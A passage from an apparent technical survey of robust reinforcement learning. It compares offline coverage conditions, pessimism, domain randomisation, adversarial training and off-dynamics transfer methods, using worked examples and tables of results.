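$$C_{\mathrm{avg}}=\max_{h,\;\tilde P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(P)}\;\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\star,\tilde P}(s,a)^2}{d_h^{\,b}(s,a)}.$$

For TV sets, their algorithm P²MPO needs about $C_{\mathrm{avg}}H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. They state that $C_{\mathrm{avg}}\le C_{\mathrm{rob}}^2$, but this can fail because $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is defined with a cap. For example, a KL set around deterministic nominal dynamics allows no change, so a log of the best policy has $C_{\mathrm{avg}}=1$ and $C_{\mathrm{rob}}=1/S$. A correct relation is $C_{\mathrm{avg}}\le S\,C_{\mathrm{rob}}$, which follows from treating visit probabilities above and below the cap separately.

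*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), which handles large state spaces by fitting value functions to the log. The log has to cover what *every* policy visits, but only under the nominal dynamics. Nominal coverage can be enough because RFQI uses TV sets and assumes a fail state, so ordinary states are never more likely in the worst case than in training. Without the fail state, a log could satisfy the same coverage condition in the two-state example and still contain no information about the bad state.

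Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study linear models with $d$ base distributions and require the nominal data to cover all $d$ directions of the feature weights. A state missing from the data can still be predictable if its base distributions can be learned from other states, but a state with a base distribution of its own has to be in the data.

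Liu and Xu's more refined algorithm, VA-DRPVI, has a shortfall of order $dH\min(1/\rho,H)/\sqrt K$ after $K$ episodes if the coverage is about as even as possible. They also prove a lower bound that contains the same measure of coverage as their upper bounds, evaluated at the least favourable dynamics in the set. Good coverage under the nominal dynamics alone is therefore not enough for the best rate.

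They conjecture that a policy learned from nominal data could be arbitrarily bad if altered dynamics lead to entirely new states. The impossibility proof of Lu and colleagues supports part of this conjecture. It applies to any log of nominal episodes, because the log has the same distribution in both versions of the two-state example. However, the guaranteed loss in that example is limited, growing only in proportion to episode length.

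### Pessimism about missing data

An online learner is optimistic about unfamiliar actions because trying them produces data. A learner with only a fixed log cannot try an action to correct an overestimate of its value. Offline algorithms therefore use *pessimism*, which means subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of any action with little data.

In DRVI-LCB, the penalty for an action with $N$ samples is of order

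$$\frac H\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat P_{\min}N}},$$

up to logarithms and capped at $H$, where $\hat P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability estimated for that action. If the log contains no sample of the action, the penalty is $H$ and the estimated value is zero.

Pessimism also explains why these methods need to cover only the best policy. Let $L(\pi)$ be the penalised estimate of a policy's robust value, and suppose it never exceeds the true value $V(\pi)$. The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate, so $L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi^\star)$ for the best policy $\pi^\star$, and

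$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^\star)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^\star)-L(\pi^\star).$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best policy's value. Poor data on other policies does no harm, because the learner won't choose them unless their estimated values are high.

P²MPO reaches the same end without a penalty for each action. It collects all nominal models $P'$ that are consistent with the log into a confidence region $\hat{\mathcal P}$, then picks the policy with the highest value of

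$$\inf_{P'\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;\;\inf_{\tilde P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(P')}V^{\pi,\tilde P}.$$

The outer infimum guards against limited data and the inner one against changed dynamics, so Blanchet and colleagues call the principle "double pessimism". It works for many kinds of models. However, Liu and Xu object that nobody can implement the algorithm in practice, because it relies on an oracle to solve this nested optimisation.

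### A log without the recovery path

Suppose a cart can take a short aisle or a long one. A delivery earns 1 through the short aisle and 0.9 through the long one. On a dry floor, a delivery by either route always succeeds. On a wet floor, a cart in the short aisle may slide into a gap between shelves, where it can reverse or push forward. One of these moves frees the cart to make a late delivery worth 0.8, and the other earns nothing.

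The designer allows up to 0.2 of the probability in the short aisle to move to the gap, and no change anywhere else. The log contains 10,000 runs on a dry floor, half through each aisle, and none of the runs has a cart in the gap.

| Policy | Robust value if reversing works | Robust value if pushing works | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle, reverse in the gap | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
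| Short aisle, push in the gap | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Long aisle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The pessimistic learner gives the gap a value of zero and takes the long aisle. This is sensible, since no other policy guarantees 0.90 in both cases. An optimistic learner would take the short aisle and might get only 0.80. But the pessimistic learner still gets 0.06 less than the best policy, and more dry runs would not change that. The best policy reaches the gap with probability 0.2 in the worst case, and the log contains no visits to it, so $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ are both infinite.

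If the log had no runs through the long aisle, the learner would have to take the short one. Reversing and pushing would have the same estimate, so pessimism would give no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that 2% of the carts in the short aisle slid into the gap even on a dry floor, and that half of them reversed and half pushed. The log then has about 50 trials of each action in the gap, which is enough, and these few records are more useful here than any number of smooth deliveries. The worst-case probability of reaching the gap is 0.22, and the working action appears there in 0.5% of the runs, so $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is now 44. $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is about 11.

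### Adding nominal interaction to the log

A log may lack important actions even in ordinary states. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) lets the learner supplement its log with new episodes in the nominal environment. Its hybrid algorithm, HyTQ, uses the regularised form of total variation, in which the adversary is penalised by $\lambda$ per unit of change. HyTQ fits value functions by regression on the log and on episodes run with its earlier policies.

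The same paper has a purely offline algorithm, RPQ, whose log has to cover every policy under all the dynamics the adversary may choose. HyTQ's log only has to cover what the best robust policy visits under nominal dynamics. The new episodes make up for part of the difference, because if the learner wrongly favours an action missing from the log, it tries that action and collects data on it. In the aisle example, a hybrid learner whose log had only short-aisle runs could try the long aisle, but on a dry floor it would never end up in the gap.

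The candidate functions must still be able to represent the robust values and the dual variables, and the adversary may use only transitions with positive nominal probability. Panaganti and colleagues also assume a limit on what they call the robust Bellman error transfer coefficient. Such coefficients measure whether a value function that fits the log well is also accurate in the states the best policy visits.

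Some such limit is essential, because nominal coverage of the best policy does not guarantee useful data. In the 20-step chain with $p=\tfrac12$, a charge of 0.05 is low enough for the adversary to keep the agent on the chain at every step. The robust value at the start is 0.545 with the better final action and 0.540 with the worse one. If the recorded agents chose the final action by coin toss, the log covers the best policy's nominal visits to within a factor of 2. Yet a single visit to the last state takes about a million episodes, recorded or new. A fail state that the adversary could use from anywhere would remove the difficulty, as would a limit on the ratio of worst-case to nominal visits.

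### Comparing the sources of data

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the figures for RFQI and HyTQ also omit their coverage constants. $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions.

| Data source | Main assumption | Distance | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Any state can be queried | TV | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min(\frac1{1-\gamma},\frac1\rho)$ queries |
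| Generative model | Any state can be queried | χ² | $\frac{SA(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ queries |
| Generative model | Any state can be queried | KL, $\rho\le1$ | At most $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\big(\frac{2}{P_{\min}}+\frac{\sqrt\rho}{1-\gamma}\big)$ queries |
| Log (RFQI) | Nominal coverage of all policies; fail state | TV | $\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^6\rho^2\varepsilon^2}$ transitions |
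| Log (DRVI-LCB) | Finite $C_{\mathrm{rob}}$ | KL | $\frac{SC_{\mathrm{rob}}H^5}{P^\star_{\min}\rho^2\varepsilon^2}$ transitions |
| Log (P²MPO) | Finite $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ | TV | $\frac{C_{\mathrm{avg}}S^2AH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes |
| Log (VA-DRPVI) | Even coverage of all $d$ feature directions | TV, linear model | $\frac{d^2H^2\min(1/\rho,H)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes |
| Log and interaction (HyTQ) | Nominal coverage of the best policy; limited transfer coefficient | TV with charge $\lambda$ | $\frac{H^2(H+\lambda)^2L^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ samples |
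| Interaction (OPROVI-TV) | Lowest robust value is zero | TV | $\frac{\min(H,1/\rho)H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes |
| Interaction (ORBIT) | Moderate visitation ratio $C_{vr}$ | TV | $\frac{C_{vr}S^3AH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$ episodes |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since an episode contains $H$ transitions and some results use discounting instead of a fixed horizon. The coverage terms can also be larger than all the other factors. On the 20-step chain with a χ² radius of 1, a log of nominal episodes has a $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ of at least a million, because the best policy always reaches the last state under the worst-case dynamics and the recorded agents almost never reached it.

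## Does training on altered dynamics or on deployment data close the gap?

In the aisle example, no number of runs on a dry floor can show which move frees a cart from the gap. Twenty runs through the short aisle on a wet floor almost certainly would, because about a fifth of the carts would slide into the gap, and a single attempt to free one is enough to identify the right move. Some methods therefore go beyond nominal data, either by altering the training dynamics or by adding some data from the deployment environment.

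### Randomising the dynamics

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws physical properties such as mass or friction at random for each training episode, from a range the designer chooses. This can help the agent reach rare states more often. On the 20-step chain, the agent continues at each step with nominal probability 0.5 and completes the chain about once in a million episodes. If the simulator instead draws the continuation probability for each episode uniformly between 0.5 and 1, the agent completes the chain in about one episode in ten.

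The result depends heavily on the range of continuation probabilities. With a range of 0.5 to 0.6, completion takes about 100,000 episodes on average. The designer therefore has to guess roughly which changes could do harm, and by how much.

Keeping the property fixed within an episode also matters. Suppose a 20-step chain continues with probability $w$ at odd steps and $1-w$ at even steps, where $w$ is the wetness of the floor. No fixed wetness gives a completion probability above $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. A rectangular uncertainty set that allows every wetness at every step also contains a floor that is wet at odd steps and dry at even ones, on which the agent always completes the chain. Such a floor is hardly realistic, so a designer might prefer to train only on floors whose wetness stays fixed within an episode. But then a robust value computed for the rectangular set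 does not match the agent's training objective.

More varied data also don't change the objective. Ordinary domain randomisation maximises the average return over the sampled environments. At the cart's last decision, hurrying is worth 0.66 on a dry floor and 0.36 on a wet one, while careful driving is worth 0.60 and 0.42. If two thirds of the training floors are dry, hurrying has the higher average, 0.56 against 0.54. The cart therefore learns to hurry, even though a third of its training floors are wet and careful driving is better in the worst case.

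### Training against an adversary

Training can use an adversary to search for harmful changes to the dynamics instead of drawing changes at random. Pinto and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 as Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL). The adversary is a second learner that applies forces to the simulated robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two learners train in turns, each against the other's current policy.

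The forces act inside the simulator, so they produce new trajectories. In the two-state example, if an adversary can push the agent into the bad state with probability 0.2, the agent visits that state ten times in about 50 episodes, which is enough to identify the better action.

However, the adversary also has to learn which changes do harm. On the 20-step chain, the harmful change is to block the safe exit, but an adversary that has never seen the end of the chain has no evidence of this. If it blocks the exit at random half the time, the agent completes the chain about once in 315 episodes, which is enough to start learning. If it begins by doing nothing, it faces the same wait of a million episodes as the agent.

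Kim and Sreenath add that adversarial training is often unstable and that an adversary may find only a narrow set of weaknesses. The true worst case may then be more harmful than the policy the adversary learns.

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proves a regret bound for an approach of this kind. Its algorithm, RHC-UCRL, controls both the agent and the adversary during training. It fits a model of the dynamics with error margins, then picks the agent's policy under favourable errors and the adversary's policy under unfavourable ones. It runs the two policies together in the real environment and updates the model. The agent must also meet a safety constraint, and the algorithm penalises violations heavily.

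The average regret shrinks to zero under their assumptions. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Lu and colleagues, because here the learner can apply the disturbances itself. But the bound contains a factor of $C^H$, where

$$C=(1+L_f+2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1+L_\pi^2+L_{\bar\pi}^2}.$$

The four constants limit how sharply the dynamics, the model's error margins and the two policies can change between nearby states. If all four equal 1, this factor alone exceeds $10^{16}$ for 20 steps. The theorem therefore shows that learning is possible but gives no useful estimate of how long it takes.

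### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath's own method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), combines the dual formula for KL sets with an ensemble of simulators that differ in physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy runs in the nominal simulator and records states, actions and rewards.
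2. For each recorded state and action, RAPO samples $m$ next states from the ensemble. A *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, assigns them values $V_1,\dots,V_m$.
3. RAPO combines these values into a pessimistic training target:

$$y=r+\gamma\left[-\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\eta V_i}\Big)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right].$$

4. The policy and the critic train on these targets with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm.
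5. RAPO raises the sampling weights of the simulators whose next states have the lowest values.

$\eta$ controls how strongly low values count, and $\epsilon$ is the KL radius. Suppose nine of ten next states have a value of 1 and the tenth has a value of 0. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the right $\eta$ is about 1.14. The weight of the state with value 0 rises from 0.10 to 0.26, and the average value falls from 0.90 to 0.74.

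For step 5, let $h_k$ be the average value of the next states from simulator $k$. RAPO multiplies that simulator's original weight by $e^{-\beta h_k}$, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It chooses $\beta$ so that the new weights have a fixed KL divergence from the original ones, which keeps RAPO from training only on the most harmful simulator.

A network called AdvNet predicts $\eta$ for each state and action, and a numerical search then adjusts the prediction to the KL limit. Puzzlingly, AdvNet's training loss as printed favours lower targets, whereas the dual formula takes the highest value over $\eta$. Below the KL limit, the loss would push $\eta$ towards zero, where the formula gives arbitrarily low values. If the search always sets $\eta$ exactly to the limit, this is harmless, but AdvNet's prediction then has no effect on the target. Kim and Sreenath nevertheless report that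 robustness fell when they replaced AdvNet with a numerical search of limited length.

RAPO was tested on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque each scaled separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Within the range treated as familiar, 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside it, RAPO kept its returns high while PPO's collapsed, and it also outperformed RARL, PPO with domain randomisation, and EPOpt, which trains on the worst share of sampled environments.

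A harder test used a simulated drone that carries a load on a flexible cable. The familiar loads weighed up to 0.25 kg on cables up to 0.5 m long. The altered test used a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, with random disturbances up to twice as strong.

| Method | Crashes, altered | Tracking error, altered (cm) | Tracking error, familiar (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
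| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's advantage is large, and since the errors cover only successful flights, they may make the methods that crashed more look better than they are. The crash rates are less reliable. Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Even if RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

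### New trajectories and reweighted samples

RAPO's third step gives more weight only to bad next states that are in the sample. If all ten next states have a value of 1, the result is 1 for every radius. Sampling more simulators helps only if one of them leads to a worse next state. Each simulator in the ensemble is deterministic, so a KL set around any one of them allows no change. The designer's choice of simulators therefore determines which next states RAPO can guard against.

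The same limit applies to reweighting whole trajectories. In 100,000 nominal episodes on the 20-step chain, the probability that none reaches the end is 0.91, and in that case no reweighting can determine which final action is better. If one episode does reach the end, its weight is multiplied by about a million, and the estimate depends on that single success or failure.

RAPO is an intermediate case. Its ensemble can produce next states that the nominal simulator never would, but the printed algorithm does not continue the rollout from them. In the two-state example, an altered simulator could produce a transition from the good state to the bad one, but the critic would have no data on what follows, and the policy would never act in the bad state during training. The stated objective averages over whole trajectories in the altered simulators, so the printed algorithm does not fully implement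 it.

This may matter little for a walking robot whose body is slightly heavier, because it reaches states close to ones it has already visited, and a neural network can often apply what it learned there. That learning is much less useful if the robot falls into an unfamiliar position.

### Disturbances inside a learned world model

If nobody has written a simulator for a task, a robot can learn one. A *world model* is a network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how this state changes after each action. LUCID, the method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), adds worst-case disturbances to such a model.

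For each action, the world model predicts a distribution over next internal states. LUCID looks for the most harmful distribution within a KL ball around this prediction and uses a detector to exclude states unlike those in the training data. It sets the size of the allowed changes with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to choose a set large enough to contain a stated share of real outcomes. The robot then picks the action with the best worst-case result.

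Seo and Bajcsy illustrate the need for the detector with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reverses. Turning right is risky near an obstacle on the left, because a reversal would steer the car into it. Driving straight is safe, since reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. Without the detector, the model could predict a sudden turn that the real car can't make, so the safe action would be rejected.

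On a real Franka robot arm, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% when it served as a safety filter, which overrides actions that the model predicts will fail. When it instead chose among actions proposed by another policy, it raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. Worst-case planning can therefore be useful even when the robot learns the dynamics from images.

But LUCID provides no data about unvisited states and, by design, excludes them from the worst case. It relies on training data that already contains the effects of the disturbances. If an oily spatula sometimes made an egg slide faster during training, the predicted distribution includes that outcome, and LUCID can account for it. In the two-state example, the model would have seen only the good state, and the detector would reject the bad one. Conformal prediction does not remove this limit, because its usual guarantee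 assumes that future examples resemble the held-out ones.

Switching off the detector would let the model predict what happens in the bad state, but the data would not support the prediction, so an assumption would have to. Ganguly and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth and that their model's error margins are correct for every state and action, including those the learner has never tried. This is plausible for a drone slightly outside its usual speed range, but it doesn't help in the two-state example, where what happens in the good state implies nothing about the bad one. A physical law can support predictions further from the data. If an engineer knows how friction affects a wheel, measurements on one wet floor may predict sliding on another.

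### Correcting rewards for the target dynamics

Other methods take most of their data from the training environment, called the *source*, and a small amount from the deployment environment, called the *target*. They usually aim to do well in the target rather than in the worst member of an uncertainty set.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an influential early method. The agent trains in the source, but its reward changes according to how much more or less likely each transition is in the target:

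$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log\frac{P_{\text{target}}(s'|s,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(s'|s,a)}.$$

Neither probability is known, so the method trains two classifiers to tell source data from target data. One sees the whole transition $(s,a,s')$ and the other only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{target}|s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}|s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}|s,a)}{p(\text{source}|s,a)}.$$

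The second term removes differences that arise only because the two datasets contain different states and actions.

The correction requires every transition that can occur in the target to be possible in the source as well. Otherwise the agent never encounters that transition in training, so it receives no correction for it. The guarantee of near-optimal performance also requires the best target policy to earn nearly the same return in both environments, a condition that Xia, Yang and Xu (2026) restate in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

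The warehouse meets neither condition. If the dry floor is the source and the wet floor is the target, the correction for hurrying at the cart's last decision is −0.69 when the cart reaches the fast lane, 0 when it reaches the slow lane and +0.69 when it gets stuck, or −0.21 on average. Careful driving always leads to the slow lane on the dry floor, and its correction there is $\log 0.7$, or −0.36.

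| Action | Value on the dry floor | Value after the correction | True value on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Drive carefully | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The correction makes hurrying look much better, even though careful driving is the right choice on the wet floor. Giving "stuck" a tiny probability on the dry floor would satisfy the support condition but barely change these numbers. On average, the correction equals minus the KL divergence between source and target for each action. It therefore penalises actions whose outcomes change a lot, regardless of how much harm the change does.

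### Filtering, correcting and generating transitions

Recent work mostly uses fixed datasets from both environments. ODRL, a common benchmark, changes gravity, friction or the robot's body shape in simulation. A typical task provides a million transitions from the source and 5,000 (about five full episodes) from the target. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert trained in the target.

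Xia and colleagues' method, LoDADA, filters the source data. It groups the target transitions by next state and assigns each source transition to the nearest group. Within each group, a classifier estimates how much the source dynamics differ from the target's. LoDADA then keeps 90% of the source transitions in the best-matching groups and 70% in the worst. It also gives more weight to well-matched transitions and keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the target data.

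*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) changes the transitions instead. Its method, STC, keeps a source transition's start and end states but replaces the action with the one that a network trained on target data predicts would connect them in the target. STC also adjusts the reward to match. It accepts the correction if a second network, which predicts next states in the target, has an error on the corrected transition below $\lambda$ times its error on the original. The experiments use $\lambda=1$ or $5$, and at 5 STC may accept a correction that fits the target model much worse than the original did.

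*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDGE, a method that generates new trajectories with a diffusion model, a generator that gradually turns random noise into a realistic sample. CEDGE trains the model on source trajectories. During generation, it steers the new trajectories towards high returns and towards transitions that domain classifiers classify as typical of the target.

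Liu and Long (2026) point out in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* that similar transitions can have very different consequences. A robot may lift its leg the same way in both environments, then land safely if its body is light but fall if it is heavy. Their method, TABB, predicts the reward and next state that a source action would produce in the target environment. It then compares the resulting value estimate with the one from the recorded transition, and gives less weight to transitions where the two disagree. This addresses the weakness in the warehouse example, where the reward correction measured the size of the change rather than the harm it caused.

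The table shows each method's average score across its main set of locomotion tasks, next to its strongest competitor's average. The tasks differ between methods, so the table cannot be used to rank the four methods against each other.

| Method | Changes tested | Best competitor | New method | New method's lowest task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoDADA | Gravity, friction | 32.7 | 37.7 | 8.0 |
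| STC | Gravity, body shape | 34.1 | 43.6 | 13.0 |
| CEDGE | Gravity, friction | 44.6 | 47.0 | 2.5 |
| TABB | Body shape, joint movement, friction | 37.6 | 48.7 | 8.2 |

The gains in average score range from 5% to 29%, but all four methods do very badly on some tasks. For example, CEDGE scores 2.5 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, at half the normal gravity, while a standard algorithm trained on the pooled source and target data scores 44.

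In another comparison by Yang and colleagues, on 16 tasks with two of the robots, the standard algorithm averages 26 with source data alone, 34 with both datasets and 46 with target data alone. CEDGE averages 52. Leaving out the source data therefore gives about two thirds of CEDGE's improvement over the standard algorithm trained on both datasets. The half-gravity task is an exception, with the standard algorithm scoring 45 on source data alone and only 1.5 on target data alone.

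Reward correction hardly helps with so few target transitions. DARA, its version for fixed datasets, has almost the same total score as the uncorrected algorithm, IQL, in the main experiments of Xia and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues. Yan and colleagues suspect that 5,000 transitions are too few to train reliable classifiers. The comparison on single tasks is uncertain. Many scores that Xia and colleagues list for one method appear under the other in the tables of Yang and colleagues, so at least one table must have the labels wrong.

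More target data can also change which method scores higher. On one walking task with an altered body, STC scored 57 and DARA scored 35 with 5,000 target transitions. With 100,000, STC scored 67 and DARA scored 79.

None of these methods provides evidence about a state that is missing from both datasets. LoDADA and TABB select or weight existing transitions, and STC keeps their start and end states. CEDGE can generate new states, but their accuracy depends on how well its networks extrapolate. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LoDADA may do worse when the target data cover few states or overlap little with the source data. In their tests, LoDADA's scores with half of the target data stayed fairly close to those with all of it, but fell more clearly with only 10% to 20%.

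### Centring the uncertainty set on the target

Deployment data can also improve a robust method. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates the target dynamics and centres the uncertainty set on this estimate instead of on the source dynamics.

Suppose the new warehouse has a rough floor where a hurrying cart never gets stuck, and its next-state distribution is (0.9, 0.1, 0). The total variation distance from the dry floor is 0.3, so a set around the dry floor needs a radius of 0.3 to include the rough floor, but then it also includes the wet one. With that set, the robust choice at the last decision is careful driving, with a worst-case value of 0.42. If an estimate of the rough floor is accurate and the designer allows a radius of 0.1 around it, hurrying has a worst-case value of 0.86 and careful driving 0.54, so the robust choice is to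 hurry.

A few target samples may give a poor estimate, so Awad and colleagues add *side information*, a constraint on how the two environments are related. For each state and action, they consider only the distributions that satisfy the constraint and choose the one that makes the target samples most likely. The constraint may limit the distance from the source, the ratio of target to source probabilities, or the change in an average, such as average speed. It may also specify that the two environments share most of their parameters.

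Suppose the floor is wet and, of ten hurrying carts, two end up in the fast lane, one ends up in the slow lane and seven get stuck. The raw estimate is (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). If an engineer knows that the distance from the dry floor is at most 0.3, the best estimate becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), which happens to be exactly right. A wrong limit could just as easily move the estimate away from the truth.

The analysis assumes target samples for every state-action pair. If a pair has none, the method uses the source distribution or gives every next state the same probability. Even the version with shared parameters estimates each pair from its own samples, so data on friction in one lane does not improve the estimate in another.

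If the uncertainty set is centred on the target dynamics but has a positive radius, the worst-case dynamics still differ from the target and may lead to states that are rare in the target data. The learner then has the same problem as before, with the target as the nominal environment. Target data help most when deployment brings one particular change and the designer wants little protection against further changes.

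### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the designer needs | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A simulator with adjustable dynamics and a good range of changes | Changes outside the range or within an episode |
| Adversarial training | A way to apply disturbances during training | Disturbances the adversary cannot apply or does not find |
| RAPO | Several simulators with plausible parameters | How to act after an unfamiliar next state |
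| LUCID | Training data that contain the disturbances | Transitions unlike those in the data |
| Reward correction | Access to the source and some target data | Target transitions that the source cannot produce |
| LoDADA, STC, TABB | Large source data and some target data | States missing from both datasets |
| CEDGE | The same data and a generator that extrapolates well | Generated states that the data cannot check |
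| Target-centred sets | Target samples and correct side information | Rare states in the target |

A designer who can change the simulator freely has the most direct remedy. If the simulator also accepts any starting state, the designer can collect data from an important state without first finding a disturbance that leads there. Training on altered dynamics is still useful when nobody knows in advance which states matter, because an adversary can find some of them.

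### Why better test scores do not guarantee the worst case

A policy's return in any one environment from the uncertainty set is an upper bound on its robust value. Testing in more environments can lower this bound, but only an argument that covers the whole set can show that the policy never does worse than the lowest return observed. Better average scores are even weaker evidence of robustness, since gains on easy tasks can hide a large drop on a hard one.

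Suppose two policies for the 20-step chain differ only in their final action, which succeeds with probability 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. A tester runs both with continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The agent rarely reaches the end in these environments, so the average returns differ by about 0.0003, and thousands of test episodes could easily miss the difference. If the deployment dynamics always keep the agent on the chain, the average returns differ by 0.1.

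The robot experiments have a similar limit. They usually change one physical property at a time and keep it fixed for the whole episode. Kim and Sreenath say such tests measure generalisation to new environments, not robustness over a strict rectangular set. Their drone test adds random disturbances at every step, but these may be far less harmful than the worst possible sequence.

Training an adversary against the finished policy would be a stricter test than a fixed list of changes. If the adversary finds an environment where the policy fails, the policy's robust value is at most its return there. If it finds none, the policy may be robust, or the adversary may have missed the harmful sequence, as it could on the chain.
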